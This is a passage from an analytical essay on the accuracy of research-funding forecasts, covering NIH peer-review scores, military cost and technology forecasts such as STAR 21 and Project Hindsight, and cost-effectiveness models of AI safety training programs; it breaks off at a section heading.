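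A relationship that is clear across a wide range of quality can nearly vanish in a narrow part of it. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Let $r$ be the correlation between scores and outcomes among all applicants, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of scores in the narrow group divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If scores and outcomes are related in the same way throughout, the correlation within the narrow group is

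$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

Percentiles for all applicants run fairly evenly from 0 to 100, so their standard deviation is about 29. Among the grants that Fang and colleagues kept, it was 5.6, so $u$ is about 0.19. A correlation of 0.4 among all applicants would then shrink to 0.08 in this group, close to the roughly 0.09 they found. Their weak result is therefore compatible with panels that are fairly good at ranking all the proposals.

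But 0.4 is an optimistic estimate. In their data, each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations per grant. At that rate, expected citations would reach zero at around the 40th percentile, so the relationship must weaken among proposals with worse scores. Nobody can measure it there, because NIH rejected nearly all of those proposals.

Restriction of range also explains less of the disagreement between the two papers than one might think, since three quarters of Li and Agha's grants are in the smaller sample too. In their full sample, grants scored one standard deviation worse had about 54 fewer citations, before any controls, while the average was 291 and the standard deviation was 574. The scores therefore explained only about 1% of the variation in the full sample too, so the papers mostly describe the same weak relationship in different terms. A 15% difference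 in citations should matter to an agency that funds thousands of grants, but a foundation choosing between two good proposals would barely notice it among the other variation.

Li and Agha found that scores predicted outstanding papers best at the top of the scale. A grant with a percentile near 0, the best possible, produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than one at the 10th percentile. That difference is as large as the average grant's entire output of such papers. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, there was almost no difference. Fang and colleagues also found more citations for grants with a percentile of 2 or better. A lottery among the whole top 20% would ignore this information, so it makes more sense to fund the few exceptional proposals directly and draw lots among the rest.

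### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications and not from the reviewers or the circumstances. Researchers commonly call 0.75 good. Earlier studies of single reviewers had found 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. Averaging several reviewers helps. If one reviewer has reliability $r$, the average of $n$ reviewers has

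$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

If $r$ is 0.26, the average score from five reviewers has a reliability of 0.64, and a funder would need nine reviewers to reach 0.75. Using the range of $r$ values from earlier results, a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. The four Norwegian funders averaged between 0.50 and 0.65.

Replacing the harshest or most lenient reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement, because Hesselberg and colleagues traced only 3% of the variation in disagreement to stable habits of individual reviewers. Much more of it depended on the particular application or had no identifiable source. Reviewers whom the funders had chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

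Restriction of range can also lower measured agreement between reviewers. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes how agreement can fall to zero in a group of similarly good proposals, even when reviewers agree well enough over the full range. Low agreement among finalists therefore doesn't prove that the reviewers are incompetent, since the finalists may just be close in quality.

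Reviewers seem to agree more about weak proposals than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82% of the time on whether to fund poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% of the time on the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap would appear even if reviewers scored at random. If each reviewer approved a random fifth of the proposals, a second reviewer would agree with 80% of the first's rejections but only 20% of the first's approvals.

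There is good evidence that reviewers' scores don't reliably rank strong proposals, except perhaps at the very top. There is less evidence that the scores screen out weak proposals, because rejected proposals are seldom carried out and reviewers' mistakes are therefore rarely discovered. It is still reasonable to expect that they do, since large differences in quality should be easier to see than small ones, just as sales forecasters could distinguish a drug from one that sold ten times as much. A funder can use estimates to drop the clearly weak proposals and then treat most of the others as tied.

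### Predicting the result of an experiment

AI models can now score proposals too, but *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that low agreement among reviewers limits how closely any method can match their scores. A more useful question is whether a person or a model can predict what the research will find.

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, wrote 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments reported in papers published after March 2025. Each question described the setup and asked for the result. Human experts got about 20% right, and 15 AI models got between 14% and 26%. The best of those models dated from late 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now, but the human result will stay relevant for longer.

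The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could predict a result. They rated how predictable each outcome was without doing the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% for the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% for those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. A funder could ask reviewers for such a rating along with their estimate of the payoff, and give more weight to the estimates that reviewers trust. But because the experts' overall accuracy was 20%, the most predictable group can't have contained more than about a fifth of the questions.

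Predicting the direction of an effect is easier than predicting its size. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. The treatments affected the simulated participants in the same direction as real people, but the strength of the effects could differ. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on real groups, which is another form of screening.

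A confident prediction can also be a reason not to fund an experiment. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, includes predicting results because a researcher who already knows the outcome can skip the experiment and spend the budget on uncertain ones. By this reasoning, reviewers' forecasts are least reliable for the experiments researchers would learn the most from.

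## Defense research: cost and time estimates, technology forecasts and Project Hindsight

Weapons research seldom comes with a forecast of its benefit in money, because nobody can reliably put a price on deterring or winning a war. But defense planners do forecast a weapon's cost, completion date and performance, and which technologies will work at all. Decades later, one can also trace which research the armed forces used. All of these affect the payoff, so an error in any of them would also distort an estimate of it. But a weapon can meet every target and still be worth little, so getting them right isn't enough. Around 1950, for example, the US Air Force was determined to build jet-powered intercontinental missiles, and its advisers did not foresee how useful ballistic missiles would become once they could carry hydrogen warheads.

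### First and last cost estimates for 22 weapons

That example comes from Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. They compared cost estimates for 22 aircraft and missiles, using figures that their colleague Eugene Brussell had collected. For each weapon they divided the latest estimate of the average production cost by the earliest one, so a factor of 3 means that the cost tripled. Some programs had ended early or were still running, so the latest figure was not always the actual cost. (Estimates of development costs, they add, had much the same errors.)

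The factors averaged 6.5, or 4.1 without one missile whose cost rose almost 58-fold. Part of the increase was inflation, which averaged 28% between the two estimates. More importantly, the military usually bought fewer units than planned, largely because they had become so expensive, and each unit costs more in a small production run. Two analysts corrected for this separately and got averages of 3.2 and 2.4.

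| Type of weapon | Number | Average factor, uncorrected | Average factor, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo and tanker aircraft | 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 and 1.2 |
| Fighters | 9 | 2.4 | 1.8 and 1.7 |
| Bombers | 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 and 2.7 |
| Missiles | 6 | 17.1 | 6.4 and 4.1 |
| All | 22 | 6.5 | 3.2 and 2.4 |

(Marshall and Meckling describe the corrected figures as increases of 240 to 300%, but factors of 2.4 and 3.2 are increases of 140% and 220%.)

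These averages overstate the typical weapon's cost overrun. The median factor is only about 1.5 in both corrected sets, and four missiles and one bomber account for most of the excess cost. So the estimates had a large spread as well as a bias. If a planner who knew about the bias had multiplied every early estimate by 2.4, the lower of the two averages, the adjusted estimates in that set would still have ranged from a third of the final cost to four times that cost. The factors have a standard deviation of about 0.7 on a natural-log scale, close to the 0.8 for the analysts' forecasts of drug sales.

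Estimates were much worse for ambitious weapons. Marshall and Meckling asked technical experts to sort the 22 programs by the size of the technical advance they required. The average corrected factor was 1.3 or 1.4 for small advances, 1.7 or 1.8 for medium ones, and 3.4 or 5.0 for large ones. A new cargo plane often used engines that had been flying in other aircraft for years, but the missiles needed guidance computers and rocket motors that engineers had little experience with. For three of the ambitious programs, the earliest available estimate dated from fairly late in development, when engineers already knew a good deal. Leaving those three out raises the average for large advances to 4.4 or 6.7. However, the experts may have known which programs had run into trouble, which could have influenced their sorting.

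These figures probably understate the uncertainty in research. Marshall and Meckling studied only projects that turned tested ideas into equipment. They left out basic and exploratory research to keep the subject manageable, and they note that such research is no less uncertain.

Schedules were also too optimistic, but by a smaller factor. Marshall and Meckling had usable dates for ten of the weapons. All ten were late, by four months to five years, and on average they took 1.5 times as long as planned.

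Peck and Scherer (1962), in *The Weapons Acquisition Process*, studied twelve weapons programs and seven commercial products, and noted that programs with longer delays tended to have larger cost overruns. Williamson, writing about defense acquisition, reports a correlation of 0.57 between the two, so delays account for about a third of the variation in overruns. A project with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 3 that costs twice as much as planned and delivers two years late has a ratio of about 1.4 at a 5% discount rate, even if its benefits are as large as forecast.

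### Why performance held up better than cost

Most of the 22 weapons fell short of their promised performance in some way. Some had less range or accuracy than promised, and most were less reliable than planned. But the shortfalls were usually small compared with the cost overruns and delays, and some weapons performed better than expected.

Engineers may have predicted performance no better than they predicted cost and time. The military wrote detailed performance requirements and penalized contractors more for missing them than for overspending or finishing late. If the electronics didn't work, the contractor kept spending time and money until they did, so any error in the performance forecast showed up in the budget and the schedule.

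For the same reason, it is hard to check a forecast that something is "technically feasible." Marshall and Meckling point out that almost anything that obeys the laws of physics is feasible at some cost and by some date. If the phrase means only that, it is useless for deciding what to fund. If it means feasible at a reasonable cost and within a reasonable time, nobody can test the forecast until the forecaster specifies the cost and time.

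Cost estimators could similarly say that they had priced a different weapon, because the design changed after they made their estimate. A guidance system meant to weigh a few hundred pounds might end up weighing a ton, or a program that had budgeted for 15 test models might need 45. Marshall and Meckling don't accept this excuse, because planners had used the estimates as the price of a certain level of performance, usually with the estimators' active support. They believed that most of the error came from design changes and that estimators were fairly good at pricing a fixed design. They couldn't separate the effect of design changes from errors in pricing, but the cargo and tanker aircraft support their view. Those designs contained little that was new, and their costs rose by only about 20%.

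Changing designs don't explain why costs nearly always changed in the same direction. Marshall and Meckling blame incentives for much of that. Contractors wanted the work, and most of them had cost-plus contracts, under which the government covers the costs and pays a fee on top, so a low estimate did them little harm. The armed services wanted Congress to approve their projects and had no reason to insist on a higher figure. (Marshall and Meckling suspected that private companies, which pay for their own overruns, would make smaller errors.)

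Some later evidence supports this explanation. The 2015 edition of *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System*, the Pentagon's yearly review, summarizes work by the Institute for Defense Analyses on programs that set their first official cost estimate when defense budgets were tight. Unit costs in those programs grew by about 30%, compared with 10% in other programs. Sponsors have more reason to understate costs when money is scarce. But a tight budget can also force a program to slow down or buy fewer units, which raises the cost of each one, and the Pentagon acknowledged that it did not yet understand the causes.

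### Weapons costs and schedules since the 1950s

Cost growth looked much smaller in later decades. Corrected for inflation and quantity, it averaged about 40% for typical programs of the 1960s and 20% for those of the 1970s. Schedules slipped by about 15% in the 1960s and just over 10% in the 1970s. Performance was not always the easiest to predict, since weapons of the 1960s commonly missed their original specifications by 30 or 40%.

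Estimators may not have improved as much as these figures suggest. *Acquisition Cost Experience and Predictability* (Harman, 1971) fitted a statistical model to programs of the 1950s and 1960s and found essentially no net change in the process between the two decades, though with some sign of less bias in the 1960s. The programs had also changed. Marshall and Meckling had expected errors for the next generation of missiles to shrink to about the size of those for fighters and bombers, simply because the technology would no longer be new. An analyst who starts from a later estimate will also find less growth, because estimates improve during development.

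The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) that the costliest weapons programs have consistently exceeded their cost estimates and delivery schedules since 1990. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programs and reports that the average time to deliver a capability has risen to more than twelve years. This average measures duration rather than forecasting error, but GAO takes the persistent delays as a sign that the schedules were too optimistic. Several programs have postponed intermediate steps without changing the final date, so the average will probably rise again.

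GAO's findings also fit the pattern of larger errors for newer technology. The Pentagon has a fast route for programs that are supposed to finish within five years. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 relied on technology that wasn't ready. GAO recommends that such programs start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, so that the military pays for the uncertain work before committing to the whole weapon. Overruns also have other causes. In 2025 GAO reported that the cost of a program to build refueling ships for the Navy had risen by $941 million since the previous assessment.

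### How the Army's technology forecasts turned out

Before they plan particular weapons, armies try to forecast which technologies will matter. In 1992 the National Research Council completed a large study for the US Army called *Strategic Technologies for the Army of the Twenty-First Century*, or STAR 21. It contained technology forecasts for about the next 15 years and research trends for the next 30, and the Army used it in planning its own research. When the Army's chief scientist later wanted to know how accurate it had been, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21 Report*, interviewed the Army's most senior scientists and engineers. The scientists graded each section from A to F and judged individual forecasts, which Lyons and colleagues then sorted into five categories. Their full lists contain 106 entries, a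 few of which concern the same technology:

| Judgment in 2008 | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 28 | Computer speed, biosensors |
| Progress underestimated | 6 | Computer memory, optoelectronics |
| Progress overestimated | 27 | Electromagnetic guns, automatic target recognition |
| Wrong | 23 | A special computer language for battle control |
| Missed | 22 | The World Wide Web, handheld GPS receivers |

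The study got a C overall. Its 19 sections did slightly better, with ten Bs, seven Cs, two Ds and no As. Of the 84 entries that the forecasters had covered, a third were about right. Like the builders of weapons, the forecasters were usually too optimistic when they misjudged the speed of progress, with 27 errors in that direction and six in the other.

Some forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with the technology, which could work and still find no users, as with the grain dryers in the Philippines. Titanium reinforced with silicon carbide fibers was an excellent material, and a company built a plant to make it, but the plant closed because nobody bought the material after the Cold War. The forecasters had also imagined ground radar for detecting enemy aircraft and missiles, but by 2008 the Army was fighting in Iraq, where it wanted radar to detect roadside bombs, and robots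 to deal with them.

Failing to predict the Web was perhaps the study's most serious failure, but the timing was unlucky. The Army conceived the study in 1988 and received it in 1992, just before web browsers became popular. The Air Force finished a similar study in 1995, when browsers were already in public use, and that study predicted the spread of the internet, wireless networks and handheld GPS.

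The grades also depend on when the forecasts were graded. Neural networks are on the lists of overestimated technologies and wrong forecasts because the Army made little use of them in 2008, but nearly all leading AI systems are now based on them. One of the experts dismissed RISC, a type of processor with a simplified instruction set, as something that "came and went," but such processors now run almost every smartphone. A new review would probably grade both forecasts higher.

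The Army's scientists told Lyons and colleagues that studies like STAR 21 were worth doing because they helped the scientists justify their programs and budgets to the Army's leaders. They said they learned nothing from the studies, because they already knew the trends in their own fields. This is a reason for caution, because forecasters whose work helps win budgets face some of the same pressure as contractors estimating costs.

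### Forecasts for the year 2020

Another set of military forecasts scored much higher. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare, nearly all for 2020. The forecasts came from five 1990s sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army project, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists then judged whether the forecasts had come true.

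A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically advanced country had built the system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into operation, even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit, and most gave half a point to the forecast of a combat aircraft with tilting rotors. The average score was 0.76, and 81% of the forecasts were at least half right.

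| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons against targets in direct view | 0.50 |

Forecasts about information technology averaged 0.87, and those about physical technology 0.65. An older set of forecasts shows the same difference. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of experts judge them. Fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely, so Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident, but about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct. Albright suggests this was because computers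 were already improving and getting cheaper steadily in 1967, and forecasters could extend the trend. But extending a trend doesn't show what people will do with the technology, and the STAR 21 forecasters missed the Web even though they were right about the speed of computers.

Kott and Perconti conclude that forecasts over 20 years or more can be accurate enough to guide research investment, and they recommended such forecasts to NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025). That is a generous reading of the score, because different scoring rules could explain much of the difference from STAR 21. STAR 21's forecast of walking robots counts as wrong because the Army hadn't adopted them, although engineers had built them. Under Kott and Perconti's rules, a robot that had been built and tested would count as a success. They argue that adoption depends on wars and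 politics and should be forecast separately. That makes sense for studying technology, but a funder estimating payoff has to forecast adoption too.

The rules were also lenient about timing. A technology that was forecast for 2020 but arrived in 1998 would still count. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier review that allowed an error of only 30% of the forecast period, so a 20-year forecast had to come true between years 14 and 26. Only 14% of forecasts of more than ten years met that standard, compared with 38 to 39% of shorter ones.

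The 0.76 doesn't account for technologies that nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti themselves call a profound limitation. They also left out forecasts that were too vague to judge and removed the qualifications from cautious ones. As a result, they scored a forecast that a technology was possible if the research went well the same as a promise that it would arrive.

The military forecasts also have no baseline to show how difficult they were. Kott and Perconti cite a set of forecasts about mental health care that does have one. In 1981, forecasters expected nine developments to happen by 2011 and another nine not to happen. They were right about 13 of the 18, and coin tosses would have got nine right on average. Some of the military forecasts also nearly contradict each other. One author expected no laser weapons on vehicles or aircraft, but others predicted an airborne laser that could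 destroy enemy planes. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. These two pairs make up four of the nine forecasts in the lowest-scoring category, and they would have pulled its score toward 0.5 whatever happened.

Kott and Perconti's most favorable figure, 89%, is also the weakest evidence. It is the share of forecasts that pointed to an area with significant advances and active research. The electromagnetic gun would probably have met that standard in 2008, because it had advanced and the Army was still funding it, even though the experts thought it was about 20 years from use and listed it among the overestimated technologies. A funder can therefore keep a forecast "correct" by this standard by continuing to fund the technology.

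### Project Hindsight

Between 1963 and 1967 the Defense Department traced finished weapons back to the research behind them. The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), covers 20 systems, including nuclear missiles, a torpedo, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. Teams of specialists compared each system with its predecessor and looked for science and technology that the older one had not used. They then traced each advance to the "events" that had made it possible, defining an event as a new idea together with the work that first tested it. Each team had about three months per system. In total the teams found 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science.

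In 61% of the events, the researchers had a particular weapons system in mind, and more than 85% of the technological events took place after a group concerned with applications had defined the problem. The department had paid, directly or indirectly, for 95% of the knowledge its weapons used, although other agencies and industry had supplied about $6 billion of the $16 billion spent on science and technology. The department took this as support for continuing to fund its own broad research programs.

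The result looked bad for basic research, and agencies that funded it objected before the first version came out in 1966. The original wording called the contribution of recent undirected research very small. After the complaints, the department changed the passage to say that research had contributed most when it was directed toward a need.

The critics had good reason to object to Hindsight's method, which gives every event the same weight even though one of the science events was the transistor. About 64 of the 710 events, or 9%, were science events. If the transistor was worth 100 ordinary events, science's share rises to 20%, and if it was worth 1,000, the share is 62%. Nobody knows the right weight, but a weight of one is surely too low. When a few projects produce most of the benefits, as in ACIAR's agricultural research, the number of successes is a poor measure of their value.

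Comparing each weapon with its predecessor also leaves out older science. If a missile and its predecessor both depended on the same discovery in physics, the teams did not count it, however important it was, because they counted only what had changed.

### How far back to look

Hindsight's teams considered only work done after the Second World War, so for a weapon finished around 1960 they looked back about 15 years. That was enough for research aimed at a specific problem, which took about nine years to be used in a system. But the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that some results of undirected research took 20 years or more. Much of the undirected research that mattered for these weapons may therefore have been done too early for the teams to include it.

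Suppose a weapon finished in 1962 depends on 20 advances: six from undirected research around 1940, two from directed research in 1953, and twelve from engineering in the 1950s. A team that traces advances back only to 1945 finds 14 and credits two of them, or 14%, to science. A team that goes back to 1930 finds all 20 and credits eight, or 40%, to science. The teams reach different estimates of science's contribution even though neither has made a mistake about the history.

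A rival study, TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), came to the opposite conclusion. Its researchers followed several civilian innovations much further back than Project Hindsight had, and attributed most of the important events to research with no practical mission. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, paid for TRACES, so both it and the Defense Department got results that suited their own budgets.

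The window probably explains much of this disagreement, but not necessarily all of it. The studies also looked at different innovations and used different categories. Hindsight separated science from technology, while TRACES separated work with a practical mission from work without one. A physicist's study of a material for a missile program could count as science in Hindsight and as mission research in TRACES.

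A longer window isn't automatically fairer, because later benefits are worth less today. At a 5% discount rate, a dollar of benefit is worth 64 cents today if it arrives after nine years and 38 cents if it arrives after 20. Slow research should therefore get less credit than fast research, but a short window may give it none. The Australian government's Impact Tool similarly left out the later benefits of cattle genetics, though its cutoff was in the future.

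Even with a perfect window, Hindsight could not have measured the return on basic research. Its 9% figure is science's share of the useful events, and a return also depends on cost. Producing 9% of the events would be better than average if science had received 5% of the money, but worse than average if it had received 20%. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering admitted in the final report that the study "did not examine the role of basic science" and stressed that the department remained committed to supporting it.

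Hindsight didn't test any forecasts either. Its teams recorded where successful ideas had come from, but not what anyone had expected of them at the time. They also started from weapons the military had developed, so they mostly missed research that led nowhere. Chait, Lyons and colleagues (2007) later traced the technology in four more Army weapons: the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. All four had reached full production, so that work also leaves out the failures.

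## AI safety training programs: a cost-effectiveness model

Project Hindsight's teams could start from finished weapons and trace the ideas behind them. AI safety has fewer finished products to start from, and some of its funders pay to train researchers in the hope of getting research later. They have spent at least $70 million on such training programs, according to Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). The most detailed forecast of the programs' results dates from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that ran several such programs, published cost-effectiveness models of seven of them.

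Four of the programs CAIS modeled were for students: the Atlas Fellowship, a summer program on reasoning for high school students with some AI safety content; MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates; a well-funded student group at a top university; and stipends for undergraduate research. The other three were for people already working in machine learning: a social event and a workshop at the NeurIPS conference, and the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest on finding hidden behavior planted in an AI model.

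### The quality-adjusted research year

The models count benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work this year by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Other work counts for more or less than this. One participant's career is worth

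$$Q = s\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,v(t)\,g(t)\,k(t)\,d(t)\,dt$$

Here $s$ is a weight for the person's job and $a$ is ability. The other terms change over time: $h$ is the share of a full working year spent on research, $v$ the relevance of the topic, $g$ productivity compared with the person's peak, $k$ the chance of still working in AI, and $d$ the discount for later research. A program's benefit is the total $Q$ of its participants minus what that total would have been without the program.

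In the simplest example, a $200,000 program supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. The program leads those who do to work on adversarial robustness for 58 years, starting in two years, instead of on something irrelevant to safety. Each student contributes an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the program produces 11.6, or 58 per million dollars. The models of real student programs also include the program's effect on students' chances of becoming researchers, through internships, PhD admissions and jobs.

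That example leaves out discounting. CAIS assumed that research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, a much steeper discount than the 4 to 10% in the agricultural studies. It reasoned that new research fields grow very fast, so one of the first three people in a field has far more influence than one of the first 300. At 20%, the 58 years of work are worth about 2.9 years today, and the ten undergraduates together produce fewer than 0.6 QARYs.

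A QARY measures research effort. If one scientist solves a problem and an equally able colleague spends the same years on a method that fails, the model gives the programs that trained them equal credit. CAIS chose this unit partly because estimating a program's effect on AI risk would require strong further assumptions about how research reduces that risk. The unit also assigns no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so it can't be used to compare research training with political work.

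### Half a research year from an evening social

The NeurIPS social cost $5,200 and came out far ahead of everything else. CAIS published the total after each step of the calculation:

| Step | QARYs |
|---|---|
| About 300 attendees, with a placeholder gain of 0.01 in relevance for 60 years | 180 |
| Weight attendees by job | 400 |
| Replace the placeholder with the estimated gain in relevance | 2,100 |
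| Allow for productivity, people leaving AI, and discounting | 150 |

The job weights more than double the total because CAIS valued a professor at 10 scientists, and the social attracted many professors. It valued an engineer or a PhD student at a tenth of a scientist, though a PhD student is expected to be worth about 0.67 after graduating. On average an attendee counted as about 2.2 scientists. According to a reader who went through the code, the average relevance of an attendee's research rose from 0.206 to 0.257, a gain of 0.051. The last step shrinks 60 years to the equivalent of about 4.4. The whole calculation is then

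$$300 \times 2.2 \times 0.051 \times 4.4 \approx 150$$

That is half a QARY per attendee, at a cost of about $17. The reader found this surprisingly high for a social, and also noticed that the code seemed to assume 400 attendees in one place and about 312 in another. (CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes.)

A gain of 0.051 is what an attendee would add by moving about ten hours a year from irrelevant work to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Because the social costs so little per person, moving four minutes a year would be enough to match the return from paying a scientist directly. But nobody could detect a change of ten hours a year in the publications of 300 people, let alone four minutes. If the social changed nobody's work, because the people who came were already interested in safety, it would rank last instead of first.

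### The results and the judgments behind them

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| *Baseline: one scientist for 1 year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
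| *Baseline: one PhD student for 5 years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The best program scores about 6,000 times as high as the worst. If the estimates were roughly right, errors of a factor of two or three would hardly matter to a funder. But the estimates of benefits rest mostly on judgment. CAIS knew the budgets of its own programs and had rough attendance figures. The job weights, the chances of a research career, the discount rate and the relevance of each topic came from its staff and from people who ran programs, often after only a moment's thought. The Atlas fellowship's organizers were too busy to discuss the inputs for their program with CAIS. For programs run by others, CAIS tried to err on the side of optimism.

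Relevance matters most. CAIS estimated it by asking practitioners what participants were working on and how the program might have changed that, which it called "not a robust method." It acknowledged that two plausible views about relevance could change a program's final impact more than a thousandfold. The models include a hypothetical contest like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but with $15,000 less prize money and a topic that CAIS considered ten times as relevant: making AI systems averse to seeking power. This contest scores 9,900 QARYs per million dollars instead of 390, which would put it ahead of the workshop. Nearly all of the difference comes from an opinion about which topic matters more. (CAIS says that the new topic makes the benefits ten times greater, but in its own table they are 19 times greater.)

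The discount rate matters less when comparing similar programs, but it can reverse comparisons between programs for students and programs for professionals, because students produce their research later. At CAIS's rate, one research year today is worth six in eight years' time, which is about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because safety work needs more advanced models to study, would value a research year today at only 0.23 of one eight years from now. CAIS found that, on views like that, undergraduate stipends could become the best program.

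CAIS wanted the models to support funding decisions, not determine them, and said that a low-scoring program might still belong in a portfolio. A social can't absorb much more money, so the figure of 29,000 per million dollars doesn't mean a million dollars could be spent at that rate. The models also ignore how programs depend on each other. They may be most useful for identifying where people disagree, and they do this well for relevance and discounting.

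### Doubts about the baselines

Readers had trouble believing that one scientist could do 84 years' worth of research in one year. The number comes from assuming that the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two gives 100, and small reductions for discounting and productivity bring it down to 84. The PhD student gets the same two factors of ten but counts as a tenth of a scientist, works at about half of peak productivity, and takes five years.

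The baselines assume that a funder can reliably pick people who are ten times better than average. This is a strange assumption to use in a comparison with training programs, where CAIS put average ability between 0.9 and 1.5. CAIS itself warned that researchers' abilities might turn out to differ by several orders of magnitude, but that one could not be nearly so confident about an individual in advance. NIH's panels could barely rank strong proposals, and picking junior researchers looks no easier. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers and found that the two who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average."

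If the funded people have average ability, the baselines fall to about 17 QARYs per million dollars for the scientist and 3.5 for the PhD student. The student group then goes from slightly worse than funding a scientist to eight times better. MLSS also does slightly better than the scientist, and even Atlas beats the PhD student. So a subjective estimate of the funded people's ability largely determines whether training students looks better or worse than hiring researchers.

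It isn't clear where that number entered the calculation. A reader who examined the published parameter files found every ability setting equal to one, got an average of one when running the code, and asked where the tenfold difference came from. The published 84 can't be reached without a factor of ten, so the factor may have entered under another name. The reader could notice this because the code was published, whereas most of the forecasts in agriculture or defense can't be checked this way.

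### AI Safety Camp: starting from the alumni

AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams that spend several weeks on a research project with a mentor. In 2024 Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, assessed it by looking up what its alumni had done. Of 101 participants in the fourth to sixth camps, 21 had published nothing on AI safety before the camp but published at least one paper on it afterward, not counting their camp project. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field. The other 8 had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

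Holton and Yagudin also surveyed alumni and got 24 replies. Four respondents called the camp pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. From all this, they estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who otherwise would not have. With about 100 participants a year and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000, the camp spends $6,000 to $60,000 per additional researcher, and most plausibly $12,000 to $30,000. By comparison, a typical grant for someone to spend a year learning AI safety research was $53,000.

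The favorable comparison depends on the conversion rate. If the camp converted nobody except the four people who called it pivotal, the rate is 1.6%, and each new researcher costs between $38,000 and $188,000. That is surely too pessimistic, since most alumni never answered. But 8% may be too high, because people who apply to a safety camp are already interested in safety and might have found another way in. (The organizers paid $10,000 for the assessment, and both of Arb's directors are alumni of the camp. Holton, who is not one of the directors, did the investigation independently, and the assessment discloses the conflict.)

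In the discussion that followed, one of the assessors converted the result into QARYs. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten quality-adjusted years of work, the camp produces 333 QARYs per million dollars. The assessor thought this was close to CAIS's result for MLSS, but CAIS's figure for MLSS is 19, and its figure for undergraduate stipends is 340. Another reader pointed out that at a 20% discount rate, even an endless career adds up to only five years. The assessor then assumed 4.5 years, counted only half of the new researchers as scientists, and got 75. A three-year delay before people start work would halve that figure.

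A result between 38 and 333 falls within the range for CAIS's student programs, but that range runs from 4.7 to 340, so most plausible results would have fallen within it. The conversion also used CAIS's discount rate and its low value for engineers, so errors in those inputs would push both results in the same direction. Holton and Yagudin assumed, as CAIS did, that more AI safety research is good, and they didn't try to measure the quality of what the alumni produced. The alumni data provide an independent check on one input, the chance that a participant becomes a researcher, but only for a program that CAIS had not modeled.

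### What happened to the programs

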